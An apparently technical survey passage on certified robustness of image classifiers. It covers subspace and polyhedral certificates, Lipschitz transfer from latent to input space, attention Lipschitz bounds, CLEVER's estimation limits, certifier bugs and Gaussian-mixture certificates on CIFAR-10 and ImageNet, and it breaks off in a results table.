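Volume is a reasonable measure if changes arise at random throughout the cube. For an adversary, giving the radius and the list of ignored directions separately is more useful and easier to compute. The volume bound took an extra 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and needed too much memory for ImageNet, while checking whether a particular change lies in the cylinder takes only one projection.

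### What the discarded directions contain

Projection lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on SVHN. The improvement in the certificates depends on the choice of subspace, not only on reducing the dimension. When Pfrommer and colleagues projected CIFAR-10 images onto 1,500 random directions, the certificates were generally worse than with 450 principal components.

The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is small even though Prach and Lampert found that low-variance directions are enough to classify the images, so the high-variance directions evidently contain most of the same label information. This may not hold for other data, because PCA ignores labels and keeps whatever varies most. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers classes that overlap in the high-variance directions, where the best classifier has to use the low-variance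 ones.

Suppose both classes are spread evenly along x₁ from −1 to 1, and the label depends on whether x₂ is 0.05 or −0.05. PCA keeps only x₁, so accuracy drops to 50 percent. The certified cylinder would still include unlimited changes to x₂, even though x₂ alone determines the label.

### A separate subspace for each class

PCA fits one subspace to all the data. Pal and colleagues instead assume that each class lies near its own subspace, an assumption called the union-of-subspaces model. Computer vision researchers have used this model for tasks such as grouping photographs of faces taken under different lighting. Under the model, a long step along a class's subspace leads to another example of the same class, so a good certificate should cover that step.

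The classifier expresses an input x as a combination of training points plus a remainder. If the columns of S are the training points sᵢ, it solves

minimize ‖c‖₁ + (λ/2)·‖e‖₂²  subject to  x = Sc + e.

The vector c contains the weights on the training points, e is the remainder, and λ sets how heavily the remainder counts. The ℓ₁ norm makes most of the weights zero, so a few training points account for nearly all of the approximation of x. Ideally, these points belong to the same class as x.

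The certificate comes from the dual, an equivalent problem. Let K be the set of vectors d for which ⟨sᵢ, d⟩ lies between −1 and 1 for every training point sᵢ. Each training point contributes a pair of opposite flat faces to K. The solution of the dual is the point of K closest to λx. A training point is active if one of its faces contains this solution, and only active points can have non-zero weights. The classifier returns the most common label among the active points.

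Every other input whose closest point lies on the same face has the same active points, so it gets the same prediction. Extending the face outwards along the directions of the active training points and dividing by λ gives the set of all these inputs, which is a polyhedron.

If class A has one training point at (1, 0), class B has one at (0, 1), and λ = 2, then K is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. For the input (1, 0), λx is (2, 0) and the closest point of K is (1, 0), which is on the right-hand side of the square, so only the class A point is active. The certified region contains every input with x₁ ≥ 1/2 and x₂ between −1/2 and 1/2. It extends infinitely far to the right, along class A's line, but the largest disc around (1, 0) that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.5. For a rule that assigns each input to the nearer training point, the radius would be 0.707.

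Pal and colleagues tested the polyhedral classifier on MNIST with 10,000 training images, all scaled to an ℓ₂ length of 1, and it was about 97 percent accurate. They then attacked a smoothed network using only changes that stayed inside the polyhedra, where the polyhedral classifier's predictions can't change. With changes of length 0.4, the smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10 percent, the level of random guessing. Randomized smoothing's certified accuracy had already fallen below 10 percent at a radius of about 0.06.

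This comparison favours the polyhedra because it confined the attacks to regions where the polyhedra's predictions are guaranteed. It also used only 100 test images. Randomized smoothing had 100 votes per certificate, which limits its radius to 1.5σ instead of 3.8σ.

Randomized smoothing gives better guarantees than the polyhedral method when the attacker can move in any direction. Parts of its certified balls can lie outside the polyhedra, and Pal and colleagues used an attack to find perturbations in those parts that changed the polyhedral classifier's answer. They have no practical way to compute the largest ball inside a polyhedron, because the calculation has one constraint for every corner of the face. To get an ℓ₂ radius, they apply randomized smoothing to the polyhedral classifier, but this produces a new classifier, and the original polyhedral guarantee doesn't automatically apply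 to it.

The method took 11.7 seconds per image on one processor. It also assumes that clean training points lie exactly on the subspaces, but real images don't. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied it to features from pretrained networks and saw similar results. Those certificates cover changes to the features, and the paper leaves open whether a small change to an image can cause a large change in its features.

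### Attacks on a few pixels

Subspaces are less useful against an attacker who can change only a few pixels but can set them to any value. The size of such an attack, written ℓ₀, is the number of pixels changed. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) extends the earlier concentration theorems to this case. If a classifier is robust to changes in m of n pixels, at least one class must place nearly all its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−m²/n), where C is at least 1. For 13 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, this bound is at least 0.81, so the theorem barely constrains such data.

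The proposed classifier, Box-NN, is more useful. It stores labeled boxes, each of which gives a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted ranges, and the classifier predicts the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1, so it narrows the gap between two distances by at most 2. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the number of changed pixels is less than half the gap between the distance to the nearest box and the distance to the nearest box with another label. If those distances are 5 and 32, an attacker can change any 13 pixels without altering the prediction.

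Earlier methods classify many copies of the image, each with most pixels hidden, and take a vote. The table compares the largest number of changed pixels at which at least half of the test images are still certified. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Data | Box-NN | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | 8, 9, 10 and 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 22 | 16 |

Box-NN improves on the best earlier method on MNIST by only one pixel, and the Fashion-MNIST comparison includes only the method that did worst on MNIST. Box-NN is also less accurate when few or no pixels change. Its advantage is a simple certificate, which is deterministic and requires only counting pixels. The main obstacle is learning the boxes, which needed several approximations even for these datasets and becomes harder on more complicated images.

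## How does a guarantee in latent space reach the input?

Pal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 certificates cover changes to an encoder's features, but an attacker changes the image. The encoder's Lipschitz constant limits how far a given change to the image can move the features.

### Dividing by the encoder's constant

Let E be the encoder, and suppose the classifier behind it keeps its answer for every latent vector within a distance R_z of E(x). If E has Lipschitz constant L, then every other input x′ satisfies

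‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖.

If x′ is closer to x than R_z/L, its latent vector stays inside the certified latent ball and the prediction can't change. So

input radius = R_z / L.

The input radius is the latent radius divided by the Lipschitz constant L of the map into latent space, so a latent radius of 2 and an L of 10 give an input radius of 0.2. The same rule applies to Pfrommer and colleagues' projection onto principal components. Projection never lengthens a vector, so L is 1 and the input radius equals the latent radius.

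The rule can be loose because L measures only the encoder's largest stretch, which may not be in the direction of the nearest boundary. Suppose the encoder multiplies x₁ by 10 and leaves x₂ unchanged, and the latent classifier's only boundary is a line of constant x₂ at a distance of 2. The true input radius is 2, but the rule gives 2/10 = 0.2.

A local constant can give a larger radius, but only within the region where it holds. Suppose the constant is 4 within a distance of 0.3 from x. Dividing gives 2/4 = 0.5, but the encoder might be much steeper beyond 0.3, so we have only proved a radius of 0.3. If L_ρ is the constant within a distance ρ of x, the rule becomes

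input radius = min( R_z / L_ρ, ρ ).

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) includes the same cap in its guarantee for whole classifiers. A larger region raises the cap but can also raise L_ρ, so the guarantee is largest when the two terms are equal. For example, if L_ρ is 5 within a radius of 0.4, both terms are 0.4.

### Latent radii mean nothing alone

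Suppose we multiply every latent vector by ten and have the classifier divide them by ten before classifying them. The predictions stay the same, but the latent radius grows from 2 to 20 and the encoder's Lipschitz constant from 10 to 100, so the input radius is still 0.2. We can therefore compare latent radii from two encoders only after dividing each radius by its encoder's Lipschitz constant.

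In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) justify using encoders with L = 1 on the grounds that any encoder with constant L is equivalent to multiplying the input by L and then applying a 1-Lipschitz network, so a larger constant brings no advantage. They also conclude that orthogonal encoders are general enough, which doesn't follow, because most 1-Lipschitz networks aren't orthogonal.

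A latent radius doesn't need to be converted into an input radius if the changes are made in latent space. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, add noise to the latent code of an image generator and certify the classifier's answer for all images that the generator produces from nearby codes. Their method doesn't need an encoder constant, but the guarantee doesn't cover pixel changes that the generator can't make.

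### Adding the noise in latent space

Zeng and colleagues mainly wanted to make randomized smoothing faster. Ordinary smoothing runs the whole network on each of 100,000 noisy images. Their method runs the first part of the network once on the clean image, then runs only the second part on each noisy copy of the resulting latent vector to get a vote. The usual formula converts the vote share into a latent radius, and the transfer rule converts that into an input radius.

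Zeng and colleagues build the encoder from orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort, an activation that sorts values within small groups, so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Ordinary skip connections add a block's input to its output, which can double the constant, so they use a weighted average of the two instead. They describe the encoder as preserving all distances, but this is too strong, since sorting turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into (1, 2). The certificate is still valid because it only requires that the encoder doesn't increase any distance.

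The table shows their results at σ = 0.25.

| Data | Orthogonal layers before the noise | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none (noise on the image) | 80.8% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 18 | 77.6% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 18 | 71.3% | 0.387 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | none (noise on the image) | 73.9% | 0.654 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet | 16 of 34 | 69.7% | 0.532 | 47.9 |

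The method takes a third to a half less time but somewhat reduces accuracy and radius. On CIFAR-10 the radius barely drops at σ = 1, where it averages 0.524 with 9 orthogonal layers and 0.532 with noise on the image. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are hard to train and limited in what they can express.

The ImageNet figures are useful only for comparing the two methods. For ordinary smoothing at σ = 1, Zeng and colleagues report 69 percent accuracy, whereas Cohen and colleagues got 44 percent. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

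The method saves time because each vote runs fewer layers, not because the latent space is smaller. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the latent vector had more than 30,000 coordinates, at least roughly ten times as many as the image. The method does not use the distribution of the latent vectors, unlike the Gaussian-mixture classifier of Emmanouilidis and colleagues, which relies on the same division by L.

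### Certifying the features themselves

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoid the encoder's constant by adding the noise to the image itself. They average the encoder's features over many noisy copies and certify that this average keeps roughly the same direction when someone alters the image. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

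Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. S is an average over Gaussian noise of a quantity between 0 and 1, just like a vote share. The argument behind randomized smoothing therefore applies, and a change of ℓ₂ length ε lowers Φ⁻¹(S) by at most ε/σ. It follows that the averaged feature of the altered image and the original clean feature have a cosine similarity of at least

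2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1,

as long as this is positive. With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, S is 0.95, and the guaranteed similarity after a change of length 0.25 is about 0.75. It stays above 0.5 up to a radius of about 0.49. This works for any encoder, however steep, because averaging over the noise limits how fast S can change.

Large pretrained encoders do badly on noisy images, so Xia and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and add a small denoising network before it and a correction network after it. For CLIP, an encoder trained to give images and their captions similar features, this raised the average radius for a similarity of 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455 at σ = 0.5.

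A guarantee about features becomes a guarantee about predictions when the prediction is the class, or the caption, whose own vector is most similar to the image's. Suppose the image has similarity a₁ to the best candidate and a₂ to a rival, and the two candidates have similarity ρ to each other. The best candidate stays ahead as long as the altered feature's similarity to the clean one is above

γ = √( 1 − (a₁ − a₂)² / (2(1 − ρ)) ).

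The certified radius is then σ·( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) ), with γ taken for the most demanding rival.

Xia and colleagues compared this with ordinary smoothing on 50 ImageNet classes, using the same encoders and added networks for both methods. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are newer models related to CLIP.

| Encoder | Method | Certified at ℓ₂ 0.5 | Certified at ℓ₂ 1 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
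| CLIP | Feature smoothing | 72.6% | 50.0% | 0.82 |
| CLIP | Ordinary smoothing | 73.3% | 53.0% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | Feature smoothing | 81.3% | 64.0% | 1.14 |
| SigLIP 2 | Ordinary smoothing | 80.9% | 67.6% | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | Feature smoothing | 71.3% | 57.3% | 0.91 |
| EVA-CLIP | Ordinary smoothing | 71.0% | 54.5% | 0.83 |

The two methods are about equally good, so feature smoothing doesn't give tighter certificates for classification. Its advantage is that one guarantee about the features can serve several tasks.

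The method works less well for matching photographs to captions, because rival captions are often close together. If a₁ = 0.30, a₂ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, then γ is 0.997, so the noisy features would need an average similarity above 0.997 to the clean feature before the method could certify anything. On a standard set of captioned photographs, SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7 percent of unaltered images, but the certified figure at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25 was only 20.6 percent.

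The reported radii are also slightly too large, because Xia and colleagues compute them from the estimated score S with no stated allowance for sampling error. For ordinary smoothing, they use a lower confidence bound on the vote share. With 10,000 noisy copies, a simple bound (Hoeffding's inequality) at 99.9 percent confidence would lower S in the example above from 0.95 to about 0.93, and the radius for a similarity of 0.5 from 0.49 to about 0.41.

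The method is fast only when used without the certificate. In LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, captioning one image took 0.53 seconds with one noisy copy, 0.89 seconds with 8 and 4.04 seconds with 64. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes. Xia and colleagues protect LLaVA with 8 copies, which raised its accuracy on a ten-class task from 3.8 to 87.2 percent under one strong attack. That attack could change every pixel value by 16/255. For a 224 × 224 image, this is an ℓ₂ change of up to 24, much larger than any radius they certify.

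### Attention has no global constant

To use the transfer rule with a pretrained encoder, we need a valid L for a network that was not designed to have a small L. Most large image encoders are transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. Their attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the linearly transformed tokens, with weights that depend on the dot products between tokens.

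*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that a dot-product self-attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A simple example has three tokens, the numbers 0, s and −s, with attention weights proportional to the exponential of the product of two tokens. The token at 0 has a product of 0 with every token, so it weights them equally and its output is their mean, 0. If we move it slightly, the weights shift towards s or −s, and they shift faster the farther apart those tokens are. For small movements, the output moves as far as the token when s = 1, 67 times as far when s = 10, and 6,667 times as far when s = 100.

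Pixel values have a limited range, so the constant is finite for actual images. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes that the need for bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice. That may be true for its purposes, but a certificate needs a constant that is small as well as finite. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, restate a bound by Castin and colleagues for one attention head with N tokens, each no longer than R:

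L ≤ √3·‖W‖·√( ‖A‖²R⁴(4N + 1) + N ).

W and A are matrices of trained weights. Even if A were zero, the bound would be √(3N)·‖W‖, where N is the number of tokens. One common version of CLIP has 257 tokens and 24 layers. If ‖W‖ were 1 in every layer, each would contribute a factor of at least 27.7, and the product over all 24 would exceed 10³⁴.

Yudin and colleagues get a much smaller bound by using the attention weights for the actual image. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights that a token gives, the sensitivity of its weights is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is 0.5 when two tokens share all the weight equally, but only 0.02 when one token has 99 percent of it and another has the rest. It is also small when the weight is spread evenly over many tokens. On a large vision transformer, the formula overestimated the sensitivity by 3.5 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for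 the best earlier formula.

This bound is sound, but only for one attention block at one exact input. Yudin and colleagues point out that because the attention weights vary continuously, a bound also follows for the surrounding neighbourhood. But continuity alone doesn't tell us the size of that neighbourhood, which the capped transfer rule needs. For a whole encoder, we would have to enclose every set of tokens that the input ball can produce at each layer, then bound the attention weights over that enclosure. Overestimates at early layers would enlarge the enclosures at later ones, as they do with interval bounds. Yudin and colleagues instead use their formula in a training penalty that makes networks less sensitive.

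The other option is to change the architecture. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance, which gives a finite constant for inputs of any size, although their ℓ₂ bound still grows slightly faster than √N. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipsFormer, which also replaces the normalization layers and skip connections. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) drops attention and shifts features between neighbouring positions. None of these changes gives a constant for an encoder already trained with ordinary attention. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

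### An estimate is not a bound

When no useful bound on the local constant is available, Weng and colleagues estimate the constant instead. They pick random points in a ball around the input, compute the gradient of the score gap at each point, and record the largest gradient length in each batch of points. They then fit an extreme value distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima and use that limit as the estimate. Their CLEVER score is the margin divided by this estimate, with the usual cap.

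The estimate can be too low, which makes the input radius too large. Suppose the latent radius is 2 and the encoder's true constant is 10, but sampling gives 5. The claimed input radius is then 2/5 = 0.4, but the true constant supports only 2/10 = 0.2. The prediction may still hold between 0.2 and 0.4, but this is unproven.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The paper's counterexample rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels before passing it to a fragile network. This staircase function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are zero and the network looks perfectly robust, although it is about as fragile as before.

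CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow also considers a staircase with very steep ramps in place of the jumps. Suppose the input has one coordinate and the ramps together take up a millionth of its range. There is a 98 percent chance that none of 20,000 random points would land on a ramp, although the slope on each ramp is a million.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They intend CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding left the input unchanged. They tested this on an ImageNet network by rounding each colour value to 3 bits. The average score against the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 rather than rising.

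The reply works for the staircase if someone knows it is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that remedy and was more worried about failures that go unnoticed, such as a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The reply also doesn't remove the basic objection, and Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as an estimated lower bound. Their average scores are below the average size of the changes that a strong attack needed, for example 0.142 compared with 0.206 on the ImageNet network. That is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because the attack may have missed smaller changes that also work.

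An estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant can be far below the guaranteed bound. For Delattre and colleagues' 110-layer network, the estimate is 19 and the guaranteed bound is 9.7 billion. If that network were an encoder with a latent radius of 2, the estimate would give an input radius of 0.105, which isn't proved, and the bound would give a proved radius of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to be useful.

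### Errors in the code

Even a correct theorem gives wrong certificates if the program computes the constant incorrectly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the certifier that Leino and colleagues published for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

The first flaw involves the same freedom to rescale that makes a latent radius meaningless on its own. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This leaves the network's true constant essentially unchanged, but once the weights were tiny, a bug made the program compute a constant that was much too small. The program then falsely certified 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58, and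 Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of them.

The second flaw was in how the program compared scores. It certified any input for which all classes had equal scores, at any radius, although the slightest change can break such a tie. An attacker who knows the network can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 networks. The third flaw was that, with extremely small weights, rounding gave a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0.

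They also found a design problem in how the program measures the most each layer can stretch a vector. It uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the most stretched direction. No vector is stretched by more than the maximum, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

Gram iteration instead approaches the maximum from above. For a matrix that doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, the square root of the sum of the squared entries is 2.24. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose, repeating the calculation and taking the square root of the result gives 2.03, and one more round gives 2.001. Each figure is a valid upper bound, so stopping early gives a smaller radius that is still correct.

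Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs that code meets its specification. The replacement computes guaranteed upper bounds using exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. This rules out all three flaws, though Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some rounding issues remain. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so it can't certify a convolutional encoder or a transformer.

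## Can a Gaussian mixture in a pretrained latent space give tighter certificates?

Emmanouilidis and colleagues transfer a latent radius to the image as Zeng and colleagues do, but use a latent classifier that picks the class whose fitted Gaussian gives the input the highest likelihood. They also train the last layers of the network to make the classes roughly Gaussian. This classifier's certified latent radius has a simple formula, which is sometimes exact. However, the radii reported for images are not proved, because they rely on a sampled estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

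### When Gaussian classes allow a robust classifier

Pal and colleagues' condition for a robust classifier requires a set for each class that holds most of the class's probability and that the other classes rarely come near. For a Gaussian class with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, the natural set is an ellipsoid. It contains every point whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean,

dᵢ(x) = √( (x − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − μᵢ) ),

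is at most some rᵢ. This distance counts standard deviations, so the ellipsoid is long in directions where the class varies a lot.

In d dimensions, dᵢ² follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Its cumulative distribution function F gives the probability inside the ellipsoid, F(rᵢ²). The class is therefore concentrated on the ellipsoid if δ is at least 1 − F(rᵢ²) and the volume is small enough:

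π^(d/2) · rᵢᵈ · √det Σᵢ / Γ(d/2 + 1) ≤ C·exp(−ε).

(The paper prints the inequality for δ backwards.) Gaussian data have no outer boundary, so the region the classifier assigns to the class can have infinite volume C, in which case the condition excludes nothing.

The separation condition is more informative. Growing class j's ellipsoid by 2ε in every direction increases its Mahalanobis radius to at most

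Rⱼ = rⱼ + 2ε / √λ_min(Σⱼ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. If a point from any class lands in the other classes' enlarged ellipsoids with probability at most γ, some classifier has robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ − γ.

We can calculate these quantities from the means and covariances, which is a real improvement over relying on unknown sets, but the guarantee can be weak. Take a narrow class with mean (2, 0) and covariance I, the identity matrix, and a wide class with mean (−2, 0) and covariance 4I. Even with the best choice of ellipsoids and ε close to zero, 1 − δ − γ is only about 55 percent, whereas the best classifier is about 93 percent accurate. The condition depends only on whether a point lies inside a fixed ellipsoid, rather than on which class has the higher density there, which is what a good classifier uses.

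The paper's formula for the overlap is also wrong unless the two classes have the same covariance. It uses a non-central chi-squared distribution, which requires a point from class i to have unit variance after rescaling by Σⱼ. If each ellipsoid in the example holds 99 percent of its class, about 98 percent of the narrow class falls inside the wide class's ellipsoid, but the formula gives about 80 percent. This error affects only the existence result, since the certificates don't use the formula.

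### The classifier and its radius

The classifier, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues call ELLIPS, gives each class the score

scoreᵢ(x) = −dᵢ(x)² − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the share of the data in class i, and picks the highest. Up to a constant, the score is twice the logarithm of the class's share times its density. Statisticians know this rule as quadratic discriminant analysis, and no classifier is more accurate when the classes really are Gaussian with these parameters.

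Each score is a quadratic function of x, so we can write down exactly how a change v affects the lead of the top class a over a rival i:

lead after the change = lead before + 2gᵢ·v + vᵀWᵢv,

with

gᵢ = Σᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) − Σₐ⁻¹(x − μₐ)  and  Wᵢ = Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σₐ⁻¹.

An attacker with a change of length t can reduce the lead through the linear term by at most 2t·‖gᵢ‖. The quadratic term is at least λt², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Wᵢ. Let m be the margin, c the largest ‖gᵢ‖ over all rivals, and λ the smallest eigenvalue over all rivals. The lead after the change is then at least

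m − 2ct + λt².

If λ is negative, this reaches zero at the positive root of the quadratic. If λ is zero or positive, the proof drops the last term, which could only help, and the bound reaches zero at m/(2c). One formula covers both cases:

certified radius = m / ( c + √(c² + κm) ),  where κ = max(−λ, 0).

In the example with a narrow and a wide class, suppose the classes are equally common and the input is (2, 0), the centre of the narrow class. Its Mahalanobis distance from the wide class is 4/2 = 2, and log det 4I is 2.77, so the margin is 4 + 2.77 = 6.77. The vector g is (1, 0), so c = 1. W is (1/4 − 1)·I, so κ = 0.75. The certified radius is

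6.77 / ( 1 + √(1 + 0.75 × 6.77) ) = 1.95.

This is also the true distance to the boundary. The classifier assigns the narrow class a disc with centre (3.33, 0) and radius 3.29, and its left edge, at x₁ = 0.046, is 1.95 from the input. The formula is exact here because W shrinks the lead equally in every direction, so the worst direction for the linear term is also the worst overall.

At the centre of the wide class, (−2, 0), the certified radius is 1.65 but the true distance to the decision boundary is 2.05. The formula leaves out the curvature, which increases the distance here. Keeping the positive λ in the quadratic would give 2.05.

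The loss can be larger with many classes, because m, c and λ may each come from a different rival. For example, if the means of ten classes with covariance I are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 4, each mean is 2.47 from its nearest rival, so the true radius there is 1.24. The margin comes from that nearest rival, but c comes from the class on the opposite side of the circle, 8 away. The formula therefore gives 6.11/16 = 0.38, less than a third of the true radius. Calculating a separate radius for each rival and taking the smallest would give the exact radius with almost no extra computation. This could matter for ImageNet, where each image has 999 rival classes.

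In latent space the proof can be tight, and where it is loose there are easy remedies. The classifier may still be fragile, because the most accurate rule for Gaussian data isn't always robust. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 along x₁ and 0.1 along x₂. Quadratic discriminant analysis uses Σ⁻¹, which magnifies differences along x₂ because the data vary little there, so it produces the tilted rule sign(x₁ + 10x₂). This rule is 92 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for the upright rule, sign(x₁). But against changes of length 0.5, its robust accuracy is under 2 percent, compared with 69 percent for the upright rule. A better model of the data would not help, because the tilted rule is already based on the exact distribution.

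Emmanouilidis and colleagues credit Dobriban and colleagues with deriving the most robust classifier for Gaussian data with two or three classes, but know of no general solution.

### Tests on Gaussian data

The first experiments use two-dimensional data drawn from known mixtures, with no encoder. The class means lie on a circle, and the classes have either equal variance in both directions or variances of 1.5 and 0.5. In every setting shown, ELLIPS certified a larger fraction of points than the guarantee 1 − δ − γ derived from Pal and colleagues' theorem. This is expected, because the guarantee comes from the crude ellipsoid condition, while ELLIPS uses the actual scores at each point.

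The comparison with attacks is more useful. Certified accuracy stayed close to accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack, so both were close to the true robust accuracy. However, the plots cover at most five classes, and the problem of mixing different rival classes gets worse as the number of classes grows.

In *Certifiably Robust Classifiers for Gaussian Mixtures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, an earlier version of the paper, ELLIPS also certified more than randomized smoothing with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 votes. When two classes have the same covariance, the boundary is a straight line and smoothing is exact apart from sampling error, so ELLIPS does better there because it doesn't rely on sampled votes. These certificates are valid for the fitted classifier, and the results show that the method works when the input itself is close to Gaussian and has few dimensions.

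### Making images look Gaussian

Photographs don't form Gaussian clouds in pixel space, so the full method, GENELLIPS, places an encoder in front of ELLIPS. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made this encoder, FARE-4, in *Robust CLIP* by training a large version of CLIP for two more epochs on unlabeled ImageNet images. For each image, they searched for the ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 that moved the features farthest from the original CLIP's features for the unaltered image, and trained the network to reduce that distance. This discourages the encoder from amplifying small changes, at least the ones the search finds.

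When the encoder classifies CIFAR-10 images by comparing them with the class names, the original CLIP is 95.2 percent accurate, but attacks of size 2/255 reduce this to zero. FARE-4 is 77.7 percent accurate on unaltered images, 57.3 percent under attacks of size 2/255 and 34.6 percent under attacks of size 4/255. These are empirical results for ℓ∞ attacks, while the certificates of Emmanouilidis and colleagues are for ℓ₂ perturbations.

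Emmanouilidis and colleagues keep FARE-4 fixed and train a few layers on top of it, which output a vector of 128 numbers. The design follows *Image Clustering via the Principle of Rate Reduction* (Chu, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used it to group unlabeled images. The main loss, MCR², expands the volume occupied by all the features together and compresses the volume of each group. This pushes each class towards its own low-dimensional subspace, at right angles to the others. In that paper, the groups found from the original CLIP features without labels matched the true CIFAR-10 classes for 97.4 percent of images, so pretrained features contain a lot of usable structure.

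GENELLIPS adds a penalty on the covariance Cₖ of each class k,

sum over k of ‖ Cₖ − (tr Cₖ / d)·I ‖²,

which is zero when a class varies equally in all d = 128 directions. For ImageNet there is a further penalty on the difference between each class and a sample from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance I.

The MCR² loss flattens a class onto a subspace, while the other penalties counteract this by making the class rounder. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that the singular values of each class drop quickly in the CIFAR-10 features, so the flattening evidently had a strong effect. A flat class has a nearly singular covariance, and Σ⁻¹ then magnifies the directions with little variance, as it does in the tilted rule.

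A 128-dimensional space also can't give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own subspace at right angles to all the others, because it has room for at most 128 such subspaces. Chu and colleagues used 1,024 dimensions for ImageNet for this reason, but Emmanouilidis and colleagues give the dimension as 128 without distinguishing between datasets.

Making the classes round doesn't necessarily make the whole classifier more robust. In the Gaussian example that produces the tilted rule, multiplying x₂ by 10 makes both classes perfectly round, and the latent radius at a class centre becomes 1.41. But the multiplication has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the certified input radius is only 0.14. The true input radius is 0.20 both before and after the change. The encoder has to suppress the fragile direction, because stretching it until it looks Gaussian only moves the sensitivity from the classifier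 to the encoder.

GENELLIPS computes an input radius by dividing the latent radius by an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate comes from CLEVER, the sampling method of Weng and colleagues. The earlier version of the paper reports using 1,000 random samples and a confidence level of 99.9 percent.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The comparison figures come from the benchmark in the *SoK* survey. SmoothAdv (2019) trains a smoothed classifier on adversarial examples, and DRT (2022) trains ensembles of smoothed networks. The table gives the claimed certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ₂ radii.

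| Method | Unaltered images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| DRT, trained on Gaussian noise | 81.4% | 70.4% | 57.8% | 34.4% |
| DRT, trained with SmoothAdv | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |
| GENELLIPS | 90.14% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |

GENELLIPS leads at every radius, by 18 points at 0.5 but only 1 point at 1.0. It is also the most accurate on unaltered images.

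On ImageNet, the paper also compares it with DensePure (2022) and a 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues, both of which use diffusion models to clean up noisy images before classifying them.

| Method | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 |
| Diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (2020) | 45.0% | 28.0% | not given |
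| Ensembles with reduced variance (2022) | 44.6% | 28.6% | not given |
| DRT ensembles (2022) | 44.4% | 30.4% | not given |
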